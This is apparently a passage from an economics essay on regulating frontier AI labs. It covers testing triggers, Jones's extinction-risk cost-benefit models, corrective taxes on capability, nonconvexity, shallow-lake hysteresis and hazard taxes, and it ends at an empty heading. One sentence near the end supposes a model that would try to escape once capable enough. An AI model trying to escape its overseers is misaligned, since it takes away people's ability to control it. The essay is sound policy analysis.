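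A risk estimate comes closest to what the regulator wants to know, because an assessor can weigh test results together with safeguards, actual use and the state of defenses. It is also the slowest trigger. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later, which is about as long as the fastest open-weight developers need to catch up. But independent review catches weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

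These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Amodei proposes that training compute above a threshold should trigger mandatory outside tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government should be able to block a model based on the results. A false alarm from the compute threshold would then lead only to a round of testing. Small but capable models would still fall below the threshold, so the rule needs a second trigger, such as a cheap screening test for any model that performs close to the frontier.

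### False alarms and missed dangers

How cautious a trigger should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of holding back a safe one and *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Holding the model back is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a six-month delay would cost society $6 billion and a dangerous model would do $300 billion of damage, the regulator should hold back any model with more than about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous.

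A trigger can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the costs are the same, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so more than five in six alarms are false. The false alarms cost $588 billion, but the test prevents $5.4 trillion of damage. The two dangerous models it misses do slightly more damage than all the false alarms cost.

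### Putting a value on extinction

The calculation needs a figure for *M*, and human extinction has no market price. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works from the amounts people accept and pay for changes in their own risk of death. In the simpler of two models, using AI for another year raises consumption by a share *g* but brings a hazard δ of killing everyone. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*(*c*). It is about 6 in the United States today ($250,000 divided by $40,000). Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, so the stopping point is where

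*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ

If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, the break-even hazard today is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Society should therefore go ahead if the hazard is 1 percent, but should not start if it is 2 percent. Jones calls these two hazards "completely made up", but the same formula gives the break-even hazard for other numbers.

How long society should continue at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by γ. If γ is 2, the value of life, *v*(*c*), equals 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10, the point at which society should stop, after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times today's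 level, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones finds the more cautious results more plausible, since with γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

The second model has a single risk at the start, and Jones calculates the largest one worth taking for growth of 10 percent:

| γ | Death rates unchanged | Death rates halved |
|---|---|---|
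| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years, unlike extra consumption, do not quickly lose their value. Anyone who cites the higher figures should therefore have to show that safer models would not produce the same medical gains. Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk falls. It also treats extinction as no worse than the separate deaths of everyone alive, though Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and accept less risk.

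### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much of GDP should go to making it safer. If *s* is that share, the rule is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is now the total risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the answer is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

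Jones's full model assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

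The paper's figures cast doubt on these recommendations. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.6 years of consumption. The model appears to base the fall in risk on all ten years of spending, but the cost on only one year of lost consumption. If the cost also covers ten years, optimal spending in the main case is zero, and it becomes positive only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, roughly the median in one version of a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed or if future generations are given some weight.

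In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questions what the money would buy and whether anyone knows the probabilities well enough to average over them. Another objection is that the model leaves out catastrophes short of death, such as an extreme concentration of power. The hardest objection for a regulator is that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so the regulator can't choose the amount spent on safety and the pace of development separately.

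## Testing whether a corrective tax reaches the best outcome

A regulator with good estimates of both the benefit and the danger could still set a tax rate that keeps a lab in the danger zone. Whether that happens depends mostly on how the damage changes beyond the threshold.

A hypothetical lab shows why. It operates at capability *q*, measured on an arbitrary scale, and all sums are in billions of dollars a year. The lab's profit is 10*q* − *q*²/2, so one more unit of capability adds about 10 − *q*. Without intervention, the lab chooses *q* = 10 and earns 50. Other firms gain 2*q* from its progress and pay nothing for it. Welfare is the lab's profit plus the other firms' gain, minus expected damage. In this example, the lab can lower its capability as easily as raise it, and lowering it ends the damage. That assumption favors the tax, since a real catastrophe may be permanent.

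### Damage that keeps growing

Suppose there is no damage up to a capability of 5, and that expected damage beyond it is 3(*q* − 5)²:

| Capability | Lab's profit | Other firms' gain | Expected damage | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 10 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 12 | 3 | 51 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 14 | 12 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 75 | −5 |

The marginal external effect is +2 up to a capability of 5. Beyond that it is 2 − 6(*q* − 5), which turns negative at about 5.3. Welfare peaks where the lab's profit on one more unit equals the net harm to everyone else:

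10 − *q* = 6(*q* − 5) − 2

The solution is *q* = 6, where one more unit would cause others a net harm of 4. A flat tax of 4 on each unit reduces the lab's gain from another unit to 6 − *q*, so the lab stops at *q* = 6.

The tax works even though the external effect changes sign. It also applies to the first five units, which are purely beneficial, but where the lab stops depends only on the last unit. The lab pays 24 in tax and keeps 18, so it stays in business.

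A regulator can find the right tax by trial and error, without seeing the lab's accounts. At a capability of 10, the marginal harm is 28, and charging that much at once would shut the lab down, just as a $275 tax would have shut down the banana plantations. The regulator can instead move the tax a tenth of the way toward the marginal harm it measures, then measure again and repeat. The tax rises from 0 to 2.8, 3.64 and 3.89, approaching the right level, while the lab's capability falls from 10 to 7.2, 6.36 and 6.11.

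### Damage that levels off

Now suppose the growing damage is replaced by a fixed loss of 40 a year, which begins when capability passes a threshold. The exact threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 7. At a capability of 6, there is an even chance that the lab has passed it, so expected damage is 20 a year. Expected damage is 20(*q* − 5) between 5 and 7, and stays at 40 beyond 7.

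| Capability | Lab's profit | Other firms' gain | Expected damage | Welfare | Damage minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40 | −8 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 10 | 0 | 47.5 | −10 |
| 6 | 42 | 12 | 20 | 34 | 8 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 14 | 40 | 19.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 40 | 32 | 16 |

Welfare peaks at 47.5 when capability is 5 and at 32 when capability is 12, with a local minimum at 7. The marginal external effect is +2 up to a capability of 5, −18 from 5 to 7, and +2 beyond 7.

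Both peaks, at 5 and 12, satisfy the rule that the tax should equal the marginal external effect. At 12, one more unit would benefit others by 2, and a subsidy of 2 leads the lab to choose that level. The external effect has a kink at 5, where the last unit benefited others by 2 and the next would harm them by 18. Any rate from a subsidy of 2 to a tax of 18 is therefore consistent with the rule there, and a tax of 5 makes the lab stop at that point. So a flat tax can produce the best outcome, but the marginal rule gives a regulator no reason to choose it over the subsidy.

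A regulator who starts from the unregulated lab, at a capability of 10, chooses the subsidy because one more unit of capability brings a measured gain of 2. Gradual adjustment then raises the subsidy toward 2 and the lab's capability toward 12. Welfare rises at each step, from 30 to 32, so the policy appears to work. The regulator never learns that welfare would be 15.5 higher at a capability of 5 than at 12.

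Even if the loss were 4,000 instead of 40, the marginal effect at 10 would still be +2 and the rule would set the same subsidy. The size of the catastrophe affects the marginal measurement only between 5 and 7.

Starting from below is safer if the lab advances in small steps. A regulator who follows the lab up from a capability of 4 and measures continually would see the marginal effect turn sharply negative at 5 and could use a tax to bring the lab back. But labs release models in jumps. If one model has a capability of 4.5 and the next has 7.5, the lab never operates in the range where the marginal effect is negative, and the regulator measures +2 both before and after the release.

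A tax that is too low can also be worse than no tax. At a rate of 3, the lab stops at 7, the bottom of the valley, where welfare is 19.5, compared with 30 without a tax. A regulator who tries a small tax and sees welfare fall might reasonably but wrongly conclude that taxing the lab is a mistake.

*The Case for Subsidizing Harm* shows that subsidizing a harmful activity can be the best policy when a government's other options are limited, for instance when it cannot properly tax a harmful substitute. If nothing could bring this lab's capability back below 7, a subsidy of 2 would be the best remaining choice. But subsidizing the lab is a mistake while a capability of 5 is still achievable.

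### What defeats the tax

The two cases differ in more than one way, so it helps to vary one feature at a time. The last column gives the capability that a patient regulator reaches by starting from the unregulated lab and adjusting the rate in small steps:

| Expected damage above 5 | Effect changes sign | Damage levels off | Best capability | Capability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as 3(*q* − 5)² | Yes | No | 6 | 6 |
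| 20 per unit without limit | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| 20 per unit, up to 40 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 12 |
| 20 per unit, up to 40, and no gain to other firms | No | Yes | 5 | 10 |

The method still works when the external effect suddenly changes sign, as long as the damage keeps growing. With damage of 20 per unit and no limit, the marginal harm at a capability of 10 is 18, so the regulator keeps raising the tax until the lab is back at about 5. In the last row, other firms get no benefit, so the external effect never changes sign, but the method still fails. At a capability of 10, one more unit does no further damage, so the correct marginal tax is zero and the regulator leaves the lab there. Welfare is then 10, compared with 37.5 at a capability of 5.

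So the tax fails because the damage levels off, not because the external effect changes sign. Leveling off matters only if further capability still adds value once the damage has stopped growing. In the third row, a unit of capability just past 7 is worth 5 to the lab and other firms together. If each unit beyond 7 also added more than 5 to expected damage, the second peak would disappear and small adjustments would lead back to a capability of 5.

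For AI, a regulator needs to know whether expected damage keeps rising quickly after the danger begins. It might not, because a loss of everything cannot get any larger, and a slightly better model may add little harm once every attacker has a capability. But different dangers may begin at different levels, and a more capable system might make the same catastrophe more likely. Either would keep the marginal harm positive. The evidence on hacking, biology and loss of control is too thin to settle the question, so a regulator who relies on a marginal tax is in effect betting that the damage doesn't level off.

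### Charging for the whole effect

The regulator can avoid the problem by charging for the whole external effect instead of the effect of one more unit. The charge at each capability is the expected damage minus the other firms' gain, as in the last column of the table for the leveling-off case. The lab receives 10 at a capability of 5, pays 20 at 10 and pays 16 at 12. It then keeps 47.5 at 5, 30 at 10 and 32 at 12. These amounts equal the welfare at each capability, so the lab makes the most money by choosing the capability with the highest welfare.

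Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, give the general argument. They imagine a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but, like everyone else, doesn't know how much harm will result. The dictator would choose the action that minimizes the sum of the firm's costs and the expected harm. A firm that pays a tax equal to the expected harm faces the same sum, so it makes the same choice. The argument doesn't require marginal harm to rise steadily, as it does in their diagrams.

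The charge depends on expected harm, so the lab pays it whether or not the catastrophe happens. At a capability of 6, the lab would owe 8, which is 20 for expected damage less 12 for its benefit to others. The state could also add a fixed license fee of 10, which would recover the payment the lab receives at a capability of 5. Because the fee is the same at every capability, it doesn't change which one the lab prefers, unless it is large enough to make the lab close.

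The method's main attraction is that the regulator can set the tax without knowing the lab's profits. But the regulator must know the expected damage and the gain to other firms at every capability level the lab might choose, including levels far from its current one. Someone therefore has to estimate how large the loss would be, where the threshold might lie, and how much other firms would gain from models that do not exist yet.

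Some mistakes in the schedule are harmless. The lab still prefers 5 if the regulator estimates the loss at anything above 24.5, but it goes to 12 if the estimate is 24. Overestimating the benefit is also dangerous. If the regulator credits the lab with 4 per unit instead of 2, the lab's best choice becomes 14. A regulator could easily double a spillover by mistake, because there is little evidence on what labs learn from one another. If the regulator wrongly places the threshold between 6 and 8, the lab stops at 6, where it has an even chance of having already passed the real threshold, and welfare is 34.

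Kaplow and Shavell assume that harm is unrelated to the firm's costs of avoiding it, because the way a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the equipment that removes it. This is much less plausible for AI, where the same skills can make a model both profitable and dangerous. A lab's eagerness to reach a level would then be evidence about how harmful that level is. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that the best schedule would then be somewhat different, though they still expect it to do better than a fixed limit. With several labs, each lab's charge would also depend on what the others did.

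The lab has to compare distant options. If it starts at 10 and considers only the next small step, it will move up, because the schedule makes that more profitable. It then ends at 12, where it keeps 32, instead of at 5, where it would keep 47.5. A company's finance department can see from a table that 5 is more profitable. But a lab that retreats gradually has to pass through 7, where it keeps only 19.5, so it needs enough money and confidence to get through the bad years. Pigou's temporary bounty suggests using a flat tax of 5 until the lab has come down to 5. This would get the lab past the low-profit levels, and the schedule could then keep it at 5.

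Kaplow and Shavell suggest that, instead of a schedule, a state could use a flat tax and adjust the rate each year as it learns how firms respond. This is the gradual method that led to 12. They mention only in a footnote, about adjusting the number of pollution permits, that the process may reach a local optimum that is not the best overall.

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, were more doubtful that anyone could measure harm, and thought corrective taxes had rarely proved feasible for that reason. They proposed that the state first set "admittedly somewhat arbitrary" standards of environmental quality, then use charges to meet them. In the lab example, a regulator would choose a capability of 5 by some other means and raise the tax until the lab reached it. This avoids the false peak, because the regulator compares the lab's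 capability with a target and ignores the marginal effect. The difficulty is then deciding who picks the target and on what evidence.

### How strong harm creates several peaks

Economists have known about this problem since at least 1972, when William Baumol and David Bradford argued that a strong enough harmful external effect makes an economy's production set nonconvex. The production set is all the combinations of goods that the economy could make with its resources. It is convex if any average of two possible combinations is also possible.

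A small example shows how harm can spoil this. Ten workers can each produce one unit of electricity or wash one load of laundry. Smoke from each unit of electricity makes every laundry worker 1 percent less productive. The economy can make 10 units of electricity if everyone works at the power plant, or wash 10 loads if everyone works at the laundry. The average of these two outcomes, 5 of each, is out of reach because smoke from making 5 units of electricity cuts the output of the five laundry workers to 4.75 loads.

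Baumol and Oates (2012) state both versions of this result in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter first printed in 1988. If costs are otherwise proportional to output, as they are here, any harmful effect can make the production set nonconvex. In other economies, the harm must be strong enough to outweigh the usual advantages of producing a mixture. When the set is nonconvex, society may have to choose among many local optima.

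The chapter also explains why taxes do not fix this. A tax can change which combination of goods people choose to produce, but the set of possible combinations depends on technology. The tax may also push the economy the wrong way. Suppose a load of laundry is worth $1.05 and a unit of electricity is worth $1. The best plan is for all ten workers to wash clothes, which produces $10.50 of value. If all ten start at the power plant, they produce $10. A worker who moved to the laundry would wash 0.91 loads, worth about 96 cents, which is less than the $1 of electricity the worker produces now. Because there is no laundry for the smoke to damage, the marginal harm is zero, so the corrective tax is also zero and the economy keeps producing only electricity.

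The damage levels off here because the victim has gone out of business. Montgomery, in *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, found the same pattern when the harm adds a given amount to the victim's costs regardless of how much the victim produces. Earlier work had found the corrective tax especially simple to calculate in this case. But a firm would rather shut down than run at a loss, and once it has shut down, more pollution costs it nothing. Allowing for shutdown introduces a nonconvexity into every example of this supposedly well-behaved case.

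Where people and factories can move, zoning may offer a way around the problem. Hochman and Rausser (1990), in *The Role of Taxes and Zoning and Effective Management of Pollution*, let homes and industry locate anywhere in a city and found several local optima. Corrective taxes were generally insufficient, so they also considered double taxes and zoning. Zoning selects one of the optima directly by putting factories in one place and homes in another. Nobody can move out of range of a worldwide AI catastrophe, so this approach is available only for more local harms.

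### Markets in the right to do harm

A government that distrusts its own estimates might prefer to let a market set the price. The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested treating each external effect as a commodity. Anyone who wanted to harm someone else would have to buy that person's permission, and the price would balance supply and demand. *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities* (David Starrett, 1972) showed that such markets can lack an equilibrium price.

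The invented lab can illustrate this if we leave out the other firms' gain. Treat everyone exposed to the danger as one seller, who offers permission for capability at a price *p* per unit. The lab buys 10 − *p* units. At a price of 5 it wants 5 units, which would bring the seller 25 and do no damage. But the seller would do better to sell 100 units, because the income would be 500 and the loss still only 40. At any positive price, the seller can cover the loss by selling enough permission and profit from every unit after that, so supply is unlimited. At a price of zero, the lab wants 10 units and the seller will give away at most 5, so no price makes supply equal demand.

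Starrett's argument assumes little beyond a limit on the victim's loss and no limit on the amount of permission for sale. Hammond (1994), in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, calls it both simpler and "much more damaging" than the difficulties with local maxima that others had noticed. With local maxima, a price may lead to one that isn't the best outcome, whereas in Starrett's case no price works.

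Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem*, accept that Arrow's markets fail but attribute the failure to how Starrett set them up. Their model treats property rights explicitly, in the spirit of Coase. Real owners have a limited amount to sell. A landfill owner, for example, has room for only a certain number of trucks.

Limiting the stock of permission restores an equilibrium in the market for the lab's capability. If the seller owns 10 units and the price is 5, selling all of them brings 50 minus a loss of 40, or 10, while selling only 5 units brings 25. The seller therefore offers 5 units, the lab buys them, and the market reaches the best capability. This works with any stock between 5 and 13 units. With 14, the seller would earn 30 by selling everything, and the equilibrium disappears again.

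This supports Boyd and Conley, because the market works even though the damage still levels off at 40. But someone has to decide how many units exist, which requires some idea of the damage. A single seller is also unrealistic, given the obstacles to bargaining on behalf of billions of people.

Tradable permits have the same difficulty if victims can join the market. Crone (1983), in *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*, gives an example in which pollution makes the victims' production sets nonconvex and the victims can buy and sell permits. The market then has no unique equilibrium, so the regulator can't rely on trading to reach the best level of pollution.

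### Whether the external effect is to blame

Papandreou (2000), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, goes further than Boyd and Conley and argues that external effects have no special connection to nonconvexity in production. On this account, an external effect is a missing market or property right, which is a fact about institutions, while nonconvexity in production is a fact about the physical world. Papandreou argues that Baumol and Bradford found a connection because of the particular way they made harm more intense, which would make even ordinary production sets nonconvex.

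In the laundry example, a company that owned both the power plant and the laundry would bear all the damage from its own smoke, so there would be no external effect. It still could not produce both 5 units of electricity and 5 loads of laundry. Similarly, an imaginary owner of the lab, the other firms and everything the catastrophe could destroy would still face two peaks, with welfare of 47.5 at one and 32 at the other.

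However, that owner would compare both figures and choose 5, while the regulator with a marginal tax chooses 12. Papandreou's point corrects the explanation of the problem but doesn't make the marginal tax work. It also suggests that the regulator should focus on comparing whole outcomes, as a single owner would. Chavas's *Coase Revisited* reaches a compatible result for bargaining, which is that the efficient outcome still has the highest total profit when production is nonconvex. People bargaining over the lab's move from 10 to 5 would have a gain of 17.5 to share, but if they bargained only over a move from 10 to 9, they would have nothing to share, because that step prevents no damage.

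Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles Starrett with Boyd and Conley by distinguishing shared goods and harms that people produce from those that exist in a given amount nobody produces. The first kind may be a by-product, like pollution, or produced jointly with something else, like national defense. Harms that people produce create nonconvexity, as Starrett found. Boyd and Conley modeled the kind that nobody produces, which does not create this nonconvexity. The danger from a frontier model looks like a by-product, because labs create it along with useful capability and there is no natural stock of it to divide up. If so, Starrett's result is the relevant one.

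Murty also identifies an arrangement that works even then. Corrective taxes may lead to an inefficient equilibrium because they rely on price alone. The economist Duncan Foley had earlier described a "public competitive equilibrium", in which a proposal specifies both quantities and payments, and stands only if no alternative would win unanimous support. A capability of 12 fails this test. Moving to 5 would cost the lab 10.5 and the other firms 14, but would save those exposed a total of 40, so they could compensate the lab and the other firms and still have 15.5 left. A capability of 5 passes, because moving to 12 would create gains of only 24.5, too little to compensate for the loss of 40. No real public could vote unanimously on this, but a regulator can calculate whether the gains from a move would cover the losses.

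Hammond disputes that nonconvexity is the main problem, arguing that corrective taxes on their own work "equally well (or badly)" with or without it. In his model, countless people each have a negligible effect on the total, like drivers in traffic. A tax ensures that the right people cut back, but somebody still has to choose the total, and that collective decision is hard in any economy. He criticizes Baumol and Oates for attributing that difficulty to nonconvexity.

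Hammond is right that the regulator has to choose a level in both of the lab's cases. But when damage keeps growing, a regulator who doesn't know the best level can find it by measuring and adjusting, whereas the same procedure leads away from the best level when damage levels off. Nonconvexity therefore makes the collective decision much harder, even if the decision would be needed without it. A frontier lab also differs from one driver among millions because its choice may largely determine the total.

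Ericson and Kung (2012) later proved that an economy with external effects can have an equilibrium even if production and consumption as a whole are not convex. This removes some of the mathematical worry, but it doesn't help the regulator here, because a capability of 12 with a subsidy of 2 is also an equilibrium.

### When the best policy jumps

Most of this literature concerns effects that are always harmful. Candela, Castellani and Dieci (2008), in *Economics of externalities and public policy*, study an activity whose effect on others is positive or negative depending on its level. They call such effects "intersecting externalities". In a static model with two parties, they find that a central authority always has an optimal policy, which may be a tax or a subsidy. This is consistent with the lab's first case, where a change of sign caused no difficulty.

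A follow-up by Schubert (2009), *Coping with Externalities in Tourism*, models change over time and reaches a similar conclusion. Tourism can benefit a place at one volume and harm it at another. In Schubert's model of a small economy that depends entirely on tourism, a tax rate that varies over time brings tourism to the best long-run volume at the best speed.

Candela and colleagues also study an authority that knows only the conditions near the current level of output and adjusts its policy as it goes. The best policy may then be unstable. A small change in the underlying conditions can move it from a low rate to a high one, or make it jump from a tax to a subsidy.

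The lab example shows how such a jump can arise. With full information, the best capability is 5 as long as the loss is above 24.5. If new research lowers the estimated loss from 25 to 24, the best capability rises from 5 to 12, and the best policy changes from a tax of 5 to a subsidy of 2. A regulator with only local knowledge reacts later. Starting at a capability of 5, it would stay there until the loss fell to 14, then let capability rise gradually to 7 as the loss fell to 10, when the tax would be 3. If the loss fell any further, the peak would disappear and the lab would increase capability to 12 with a subsidy.

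Once the lab is at 12, the marginal effect stays at +2 even if the loss rises to 40 or 4,000, so the regulator keeps the subsidy in place. Temporary optimism about the danger could therefore change policy permanently.

Picking the wrong peak does little harm near the jump, because the two peaks are equally high at a loss of 24.5. A regulator who picks the wrong one when the loss is 24 or 25 gives up only 0.5. Farther from that point, mistakes in one direction can be much worse than in the other. Staying at 5 gives up at most 24.5, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Going to 12 gives up 15.5 if the loss is 40, and almost 4,000 if the loss is 4,000. The lower capability is therefore the better choice when the evidence puts the loss near 24.5 but cannot rule out something far larger.

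Candela and colleagues add that tradable rights can produce the same economic result as a tax but differ from it politically. A lab may operate at the same capability whether it has to buy permission or pay a tax, but the money can go to different people, and those people may not be equally willing to defend the policy when the estimates change.

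## Allowing for damage that cannot be undone

The invented lab could end its damage by lowering its capability, but real damage often outlasts its cause. A lab that stops selling a model cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, and extinction is permanent. When damage persists, the regulator has to plan over time, and the best plan may depend on how much damage has already built up.

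### How a lake flips

Economists often study lasting damage through the example of a shallow lake surrounded by farms. Fertilizer raises harvests, but some of its phosphorus washes into the water. The lake may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn green. Phosphorus feeds algae, the algae block the light, and the plants on the lake bottom die. The water fleas that ate the algae then disappear too. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, take an equation for this process from ecology:

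dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The loading, *a*, is the phosphorus that arrives from farms and sewage. The lake loses *bx* as phosphorus sinks, flows out or passes into other living things. The last term is phosphorus that the lake releases from within. This release is tiny in a clear lake (0.01 when *x* is 0.1), much larger in a murky one (0.5 when *x* is 1), and never more than 1.

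Whether the lake can recover depends on *b*, the rate at which it cleans itself. Solving the equation for four values of *b* gives:

| *b* | Clear lake flips when loading exceeds | Murky lake clears when loading falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No flip | No flip |
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | Never clears |

If *b* is at least 3√3/8, or about 0.65, an extra unit of phosphorus always adds at least as much to the loss as to the release. The lake then changes gradually, getting murkier as loading rises and clearing as loading falls.

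If *b* is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake flips at one loading and recovers only at a lower one, a pattern called hysteresis. When *b* is 0.6, the farms must cut loading by about 12 percent from the flip point to clear the lake, and when *b* is 0.52, they must cut it by almost three quarters.

If *b* is 0.5 or less, the flip is permanent. With *b* at 0.4 and no fertilizer, a lake at *x* = 2 loses 0.8 units of phosphorus and releases the same amount, so it stays murky forever. Only changing *b* can then restore the lake, for example by stocking it with a different kind of fish.

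### Why the starting point matters

Mäler and colleagues set *b* at 0.6 and suppose that several communities share the lake. Each gains ln(*aᵢ*) from its own loading *aᵢ* and loses *x*² from murky water. The best total loading is about 0.1, which keeps the lake clear, with *x* at 0.33. That loading is only 2 percent below the level at which the lake flips, so a small mistake could flip it.

A loading of 0.1 also keeps a murky lake murky, with *x* at 1. A regulator can therefore allow 0.1 at once if the lake is clear, but if it is murky, the regulator has to cut loading below 0.09 and wait for the water to clear before allowing 0.1.

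Without cooperation, two communities can end up in either of two equilibria. In one, total loading is 0.1012 and the lake stays clear. In the other, total loading is 0.2108 and the lake is murky, with *x* at 1.51. By the model's measure of welfare, the murky equilibrium is as bad for each community as keeping the clear lake but having to cut its own loading by about three quarters.

Starting conditions can also change which outcome is worth aiming for. If the communities cooperate and discount the future at 3 percent, the best plan leads to a clear lake from any starting point. If they discount it at more than 10 percent, or do not cooperate, there can be a dividing level of phosphorus, known as a Skiba point. The lake ends up clear if it starts below that level and murky if it starts above it. Cleaning up reduces harvests now and brings benefits later, so impatient communities may protect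 a clear lake but not restore a murky one.

### A constant tax on a shared lake

In principle, a continuously changing tax on loading could lead the communities along the best path. Mäler and colleagues consider such a tax impractical and test a constant one, set at the rate that would support the best final state.

The constant tax works for two communities. Even if they start in the murky equilibrium, they reduce their loading enough for the lake to clear, then settle at the best final level. With 100 communities the tax may fail, because under the tax the lake has a second stable state at *x* = 1.

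This is because each of two communities bears half the damage and so cuts back further when the lake is murky, while each of 100 bears only 1 percent and responds mostly to the tax. The tax holds total loading near 0.1 whatever the state of the lake, which is too high to clear a murky one. The regulator would need a higher tax during the cleanup and a lower one afterward, much like Pigou's temporary bounty in reverse.

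### A threshold that nobody can see

In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel consider a natural resource, such as a wetland, whose ecosystem collapses if people use up too much of it. Unlike the managers of the lake, the manager of this resource does not know where the tipping point is.

If the manager knows the threshold, the best plan stops short of it, and the size of the loss makes no difference. If the threshold is fixed but unknown, any level that the resource has already reached without a collapse is safe, and only going further carries risk. There is then a range of best places to stop, and the right one depends on where the resource started.

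Suppose that the invented lab's threshold lies somewhere between 5 and 7, that everyone would notice a crossing at once, and that the loss would be permanent. If the lab is at a capability of 5, it should stay there, as before. But if it has already reached 6 without harm, the threshold must be higher than 6. The lab should then stay at 6, where welfare is 54, because going back to 5 would lower welfare to 47.5 without making anyone safer. The best level therefore depends on how far the lab has already gone, even when the technology and the danger are the same.

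If catastrophe can strike at random, as a forest fire or a disease might, no level is completely safe, and a year without disaster doesn't make the next year safe. There is again a single best level to stop at, but the danger shifts it. Tsur and Zemel note that random danger usually calls for restraint, though in some models it leads people to use a resource faster so that they benefit before the disaster comes.

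An AI model could pose either kind of danger. If a model would try to escape as soon as it became capable enough, a year of uneventful use is good evidence that it is not yet that capable. If the danger is that an attacker will eventually find a way to misuse it, each further year of use brings another chance of disaster.

### Taxing the hazard

A tax on expected harm can also cover a danger that builds up over time. In *Regulating Environmental Threats* (2006), Tsur and Zemel model an economy that can use clean energy or fossil fuel. Fossil emissions accumulate in a stock *Q*, whose only harm is to raise the hazard *h*(*Q*) of a catastrophe that ends all economic activity. Each household ignores its own effect on this hazard, so households together burn too much fuel.

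A tax on emissions corrects this. When the economy has settled down, the right rate is

β = *u*(*c*) *h*′(*Q*) / {*u*′(*c*) [ρ + *h*(*Q*)] [ρ + *h*(*Q*) + δ]}

where *c* is consumption, *u* is the satisfaction people get from it, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and δ is the rate at which the stock decays.

The paper calculates the tax for an invented economy in which people consume 1.883 units a year. Tsur and Zemel scale satisfaction so that a year of life is worth that year's consumption. With a discount rate of 0.5 percent and a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the whole future is worth 1.883/0.0051, or about 369 units. One more unit of *Q* raises the yearly hazard by 0.000099, an expected loss of 369 × 0.000099, or about 0.037 units a year. Dividing by 0.0111 adds up that loss over future years, allowing for discounting, decay and the chance that catastrophe comes first.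 The tax is therefore 3.29 per unit of emissions.

This tax cuts fuel use by 77 percent and the hazard by 94 percent. The chance of catastrophe within a century falls from about 16 percent to 1 percent. Consumption ends up 7 percent higher, partly because people save more when they are more likely to have a future.

The rate depends heavily on the value of a year of life and on how fast capability decays. Using Jones's figure for the United States, where a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, would make the tax about six times as high if nothing else changed. Capability also does not decay as pollution does, and setting decay to zero with the other figures unchanged would more than double the tax, to about 7.2.

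A hazard tax also has a problem when damage levels off. Tsur and Zemel assume a single optimal path, which leaves out cases with several peaks. In their example, the hazard approaches a maximum of 1 percent a year as the stock grows. At a stock of 500, the hazard would be close to that maximum, and another unit would raise it by less than a hundredth as much as the first unit did, so the marginal tax would be very low. The example avoids this only because the stock settles at about 19 without the tax.

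### Two sources of danger and one source of protection

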